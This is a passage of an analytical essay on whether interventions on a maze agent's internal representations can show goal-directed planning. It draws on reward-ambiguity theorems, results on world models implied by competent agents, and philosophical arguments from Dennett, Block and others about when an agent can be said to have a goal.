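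Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible description of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias distorts each decision. This argument applies poorly to a maze agent. Value iteration with a reward at the cheese is a very short program, and for an agent that solves every maze it may be the shortest description of the policy. The indifferent planner, whose official reward is zero, would then have to contain a search for the cheese to produce the right moves. The theorem therefore leaves the agent's reward undetermined, but it does not show that it is impossible to tell whether the agent searches.

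### Why edits don't settle the reward

World-state edits add evidence about the mechanism, but they don't remove the ambiguity about reward. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss edits, so this argument is an inference from their theorem. Let $x$ be the agent's ordinary input and let $e$ specify which activations an edit changes and to what values. The network and the editing procedure together form a larger policy, $\pi(x, e)$, which returns a move for every combination of input and edit. The one-line proof works for any mapping from situations to actions, so every reward function still has a planner that produces $\pi(x, e)$. Recording the activations doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because one can treat them as part of the output.

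An indifferent planner should keep walking to the cheese when the cheese's reward changes. Testing this by devaluation requires the experimenter to decide beforehand that the edited activations hold the reward. A defender of the indifferent planner can say instead that the activations are one more feature of the situation, to which the agent responds by staying away.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because observation can't supply either. For a maze agent these assumptions can be mild. An experimenter can reasonably prefer the explanation that the agent has a reward at the cheese to the explanation that it has a separate reward for every move it makes. But that preference comes from the experimenter, and no further edit will confirm it.

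Looking inside the agent can narrow the possible explanations of its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must call or fold. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. A second estimates it from Bob's confident play and calls if it is below a half, because this Alice wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. Both programs call. If an edit lowered the estimate from the cards below a half, the first program would fold and the second would still call.

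This interpretation depends on what the numbers inside the program represent. If the variable labelled as an estimate from the cards tracked something else, the edit would show only that some number affects the decision. The eleven cheese channels in the maze network raise the same doubt, because they might represent a belief about the cheese or only a destination.

### Too many mazes for a table

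An agent with a network of ordinary size cannot have learned the right move for every situation by rote, because even small mazes have too many situations to memorize.

A loop-free maze in which every square is reachable is a spanning tree of the grid, and Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the number of such trees. One writes a matrix with a row and a column for each square, puts each square's number of neighbours on the diagonal, and puts −1 wherever two squares are neighbours. After deleting one row and the matching column, one takes the determinant. For a 5-by-5 grid, the answer is 557,568,000 mazes. Each has 25 possible starts and 24 remaining targets, or 600 pairs, so there are

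$$557{,}568{,}000 \times 600 = 334{,}540{,}800{,}000$$

situations in all.

A network with 19 million parameters, a plausible size for a maze-solving transformer, would have to store about 17,600 situations per parameter. Even if it could use all 32 bits of every parameter as storage, it would have to store about 550 situations per bit. Treating rotated and mirrored mazes as the same reduces the number by at most a factor of eight. Edits that create loops increase the number of situations, because the 40 connections of a 5-by-5 grid can be open or closed in about 1.1 trillion combinations.

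However, this rules out only a table with a separate entry for each whole maze. The correct moves follow regular patterns, so a much smaller program can produce them. For example, dead-end filling solves all 557,568,000 mazes in a few lines of code.

The network also has enough parameters to store a table of local responses. Suppose a policy reads only the 3-by-3 block of squares around the agent and the target's position relative to the agent. The block contains 12 connections, which can be open or closed in 4,096 ways, and the target can be in at most 80 relative positions. The table would therefore need at most 327,680 entries, fewer than one for every fifty parameters. Such a policy would go wrong wherever a distant wall determines the route, but a network could do much better by combining many local rules across its layers. Only the harder tests, such as detours in mazes with loops,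 provide evidence against that possibility.

### What success at long goals implies

Richens and colleagues start from the agent's competence instead of its size. They assume a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For each goal up to depth $n$, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ has at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible agent's probability of success.

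The proof recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Imagine an icy passage where the move east works with unknown probability $P$. The agent has to return to the passage and try the move $n$ times, and it can aim either for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$. When $r$ is small, a competent agent aims for more than $r$. As the experimenter raises $r$, the agent switches to the other option at around the median number of successes, which is close to $nP$. The point at which it switches therefore gives an estimate $\hat{P}$, whose error satisfies

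$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 2 is 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to 0.43 at depth 4 and 0.11 at depth 51. In an ordinary maze, each move either works or doesn't, so $P$ is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero at any depth above 1.

Real agents rarely keep their failure rate below a fixed limit on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth $n$, their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound meaningless. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

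Richens and colleagues show that one-step goals reveal nothing about transitions by constructing an agent that is optimal at all such goals whatever the transition probability is. The first move after an edit can still be informative, because the first move of a long detour serves a goal many steps away.

The theorem can't establish that an agent uses a world model, because a large enough lookup table, with the right move for every history and goal, would also satisfy it. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from the moves the table lists for the either-or goals, although no entry represents where a move leads. A reactive policy can therefore contain all the information in an accurate world model without ever computing the consequences of a move.

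Richens and colleagues also warn that evidence from edits can be circular. If researchers assume that an agent will adapt sensibly whenever they change its internal state, they are close to assuming that it has a causal world model, which is what they wanted to establish. The warning applies less to experimenters who measure how often the agent adapts, rather than assuming it will, and who give a reactive baseline the same edits. But if the baseline also passes, they still can't tell whether the agent has a stable goal or a stimulus-response mapping.

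A variant of the theorem could make edits more informative. Assuming the agent acts competently by the standards of its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. An experimenter could close a passage in the agent's map, then give the agent either-or goals involving that passage and several others. If the recovered model differs only at the edited passage, the edit probably changed only that fact in the map. This would require an agent that accepts many goals as input, such as a language model given its goal in a prompt.

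### Guarantees for single connections

Success at every goal up to a given depth is a demanding assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that it fails at sufficient depth for any imperfect agent whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent fails more often than that.

They therefore test transitions one at a time. For each transition, they select goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition and no other. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, its policy determines an estimate of the transition probability with

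$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.24 at depth 2 and 0.04 at depth 51, so even goals of modest depth now give useful information. The procedure compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, which a maze's designer knows. Lu and colleagues prove that, for transitions that do not pass, any world model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the true one by more than a trivial amount.

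An agent can therefore model the connections in a test well and the rest of the maze poorly. Lu and colleagues point out that success at long tasks often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, while errors elsewhere do no harm. In a maze, an experimenter should close passages throughout the grid and report which ones the agent rerouted around, since success near the usual route is weak evidence about how well the agent models distant corners.

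### Is there still a fact about the goal?

If several descriptions fit every move, there may be no further fact about which one is correct. Philosophers have long disagreed about this.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this method the intentional stance. Observers can choose whether to adopt it, but how well it works is an objective fact. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern won't move, which we already knew. By contrast, "the agent wants the cheese and believes that x is closed" could predict routes in thousands of layouts that nobody had examined.

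Dennett supports this with imaginary Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. If they don't recognize that the broker is ordering 500 shares of General Motors, they miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order with countless other finger movements and sounds. Similarly, a full record of a network's activations might not show that very different routes all end at the cheese.

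Dennett's criterion gives a planner and a reactive policy the same goal if they respond alike to everything, but it doesn't answer the question about their mechanisms. Dennett does expect versatile behaviour to require a rich internal organization. A simple thermostat's states could just as well be about the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. If engineers gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations would fit. But he accepts that two interpretations may remain equally good, in which case there is no further fact about which is right.

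*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This excludes the thermostat. The condition suits edit tests well. Describing an agent's routes as a search for the corner adds nothing if the rule "go up or right wherever the way is open" accounts for all of them. But if the routes have only their destination in common, the goal unifies them.

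### The lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that behaviour can't settle the matter, even if we include everything a system would do in other circumstances. He imagines a machine that converses by typing. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one side always replies sensibly. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever reply is the programmers' work.

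The corresponding maze agent would look up each move in a complete table, using its represented layout, position and target. It would pass every world-state edit that changes only those three representations, even one that requires a long detour, without working out where any move leads. If Block is right, this agent and a planner differ in a way that matters even though they make the same moves. Researchers would then have to trace the effects of an edit through the network, as with the Sokoban paths, because a higher success rate alone can't show the difference.

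There are too many mazes for a network of ordinary size to work like this table, but Block's argument requires only that the same behaviour could have two different sources, not that his machine be practical. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. A similar objection applies to mazes, since a table for 5-by-5 grids has no answer when someone adds a sixth row. Block would reply by making the table bigger, as he does for longer conversations. A large enough table exists for any given maze size, but no table covers every size, so the dispute is about whether behaviour beyond a table's range counts.

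Block's argument also doesn't specify what kind of processing is sufficient for intelligence; it only excludes one kind. He suggests that the missing richness may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more. A network that extends paths with local filters lies somewhere between the table and a textbook planner, and Block's example doesn't determine how to classify it.

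### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped with probability 0.75, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change should choose left.

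This definition excludes accidental success. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The definition also works for a single choice between left and right. Orseau and colleagues' approach, which tests whether a goal gives a compact description of behaviour, is hard to apply there because the behaviour is already as short as it can be.

By this standard, a trained network that passes every edit might still not be an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy with frozen weights generally isn't one, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process qualifies, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

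A wall edit complicates this verdict. Closing x changes what a move east would do in the represented maze, and the network changes its moves accordingly. If we treat the wall as part of how the world works, the network has adapted its policy, but if we treat it as part of the current state, the same policy has responded to a different input. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Extending this to walls is an inference, but it suggests that the definition gives no single answer for an edited network. The definition also doesn't separate planners from reactive policies, because a reactive policy that takes the walls as input would change its moves too.

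### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the most sceptical position. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. Their strongest argument is about how finely to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, food in general or something yellow. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. An experimenter can keep adding conditions to the goal's description indefinitely, and each addition creates another candidate goal.

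Reaching the target is no evidence of a goal when every route leads there. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as optimal pursuit. Edit tests can avoid this by including routes that miss the target and by checking how often a random walker reaches it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether networks store their goals in a recognizable form. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither type did better than chance. They conclude that different networks realize the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognize it, though they concede that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. The result is weak evidence about world-state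 edits because the classifiers compared weights across many separately trained networks, whereas an edit changes activations within one network, where the experimenter can locate the relevant feature first.

The argument about specification is harder to answer. An edit that separates the cheese from other yellow objects rules out one rival goal, and an edit that separates this piece from other pieces rules out another, but no finite series of edits excludes every rival. A claim that an agent has a stable goal is therefore relative to the alternatives the experimenter has tested. The result can still be objective in Dennett's sense, because two laboratories that agree on the candidate goals and the edits can check which candidate better predicts the agent's routes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions and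 apply the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.
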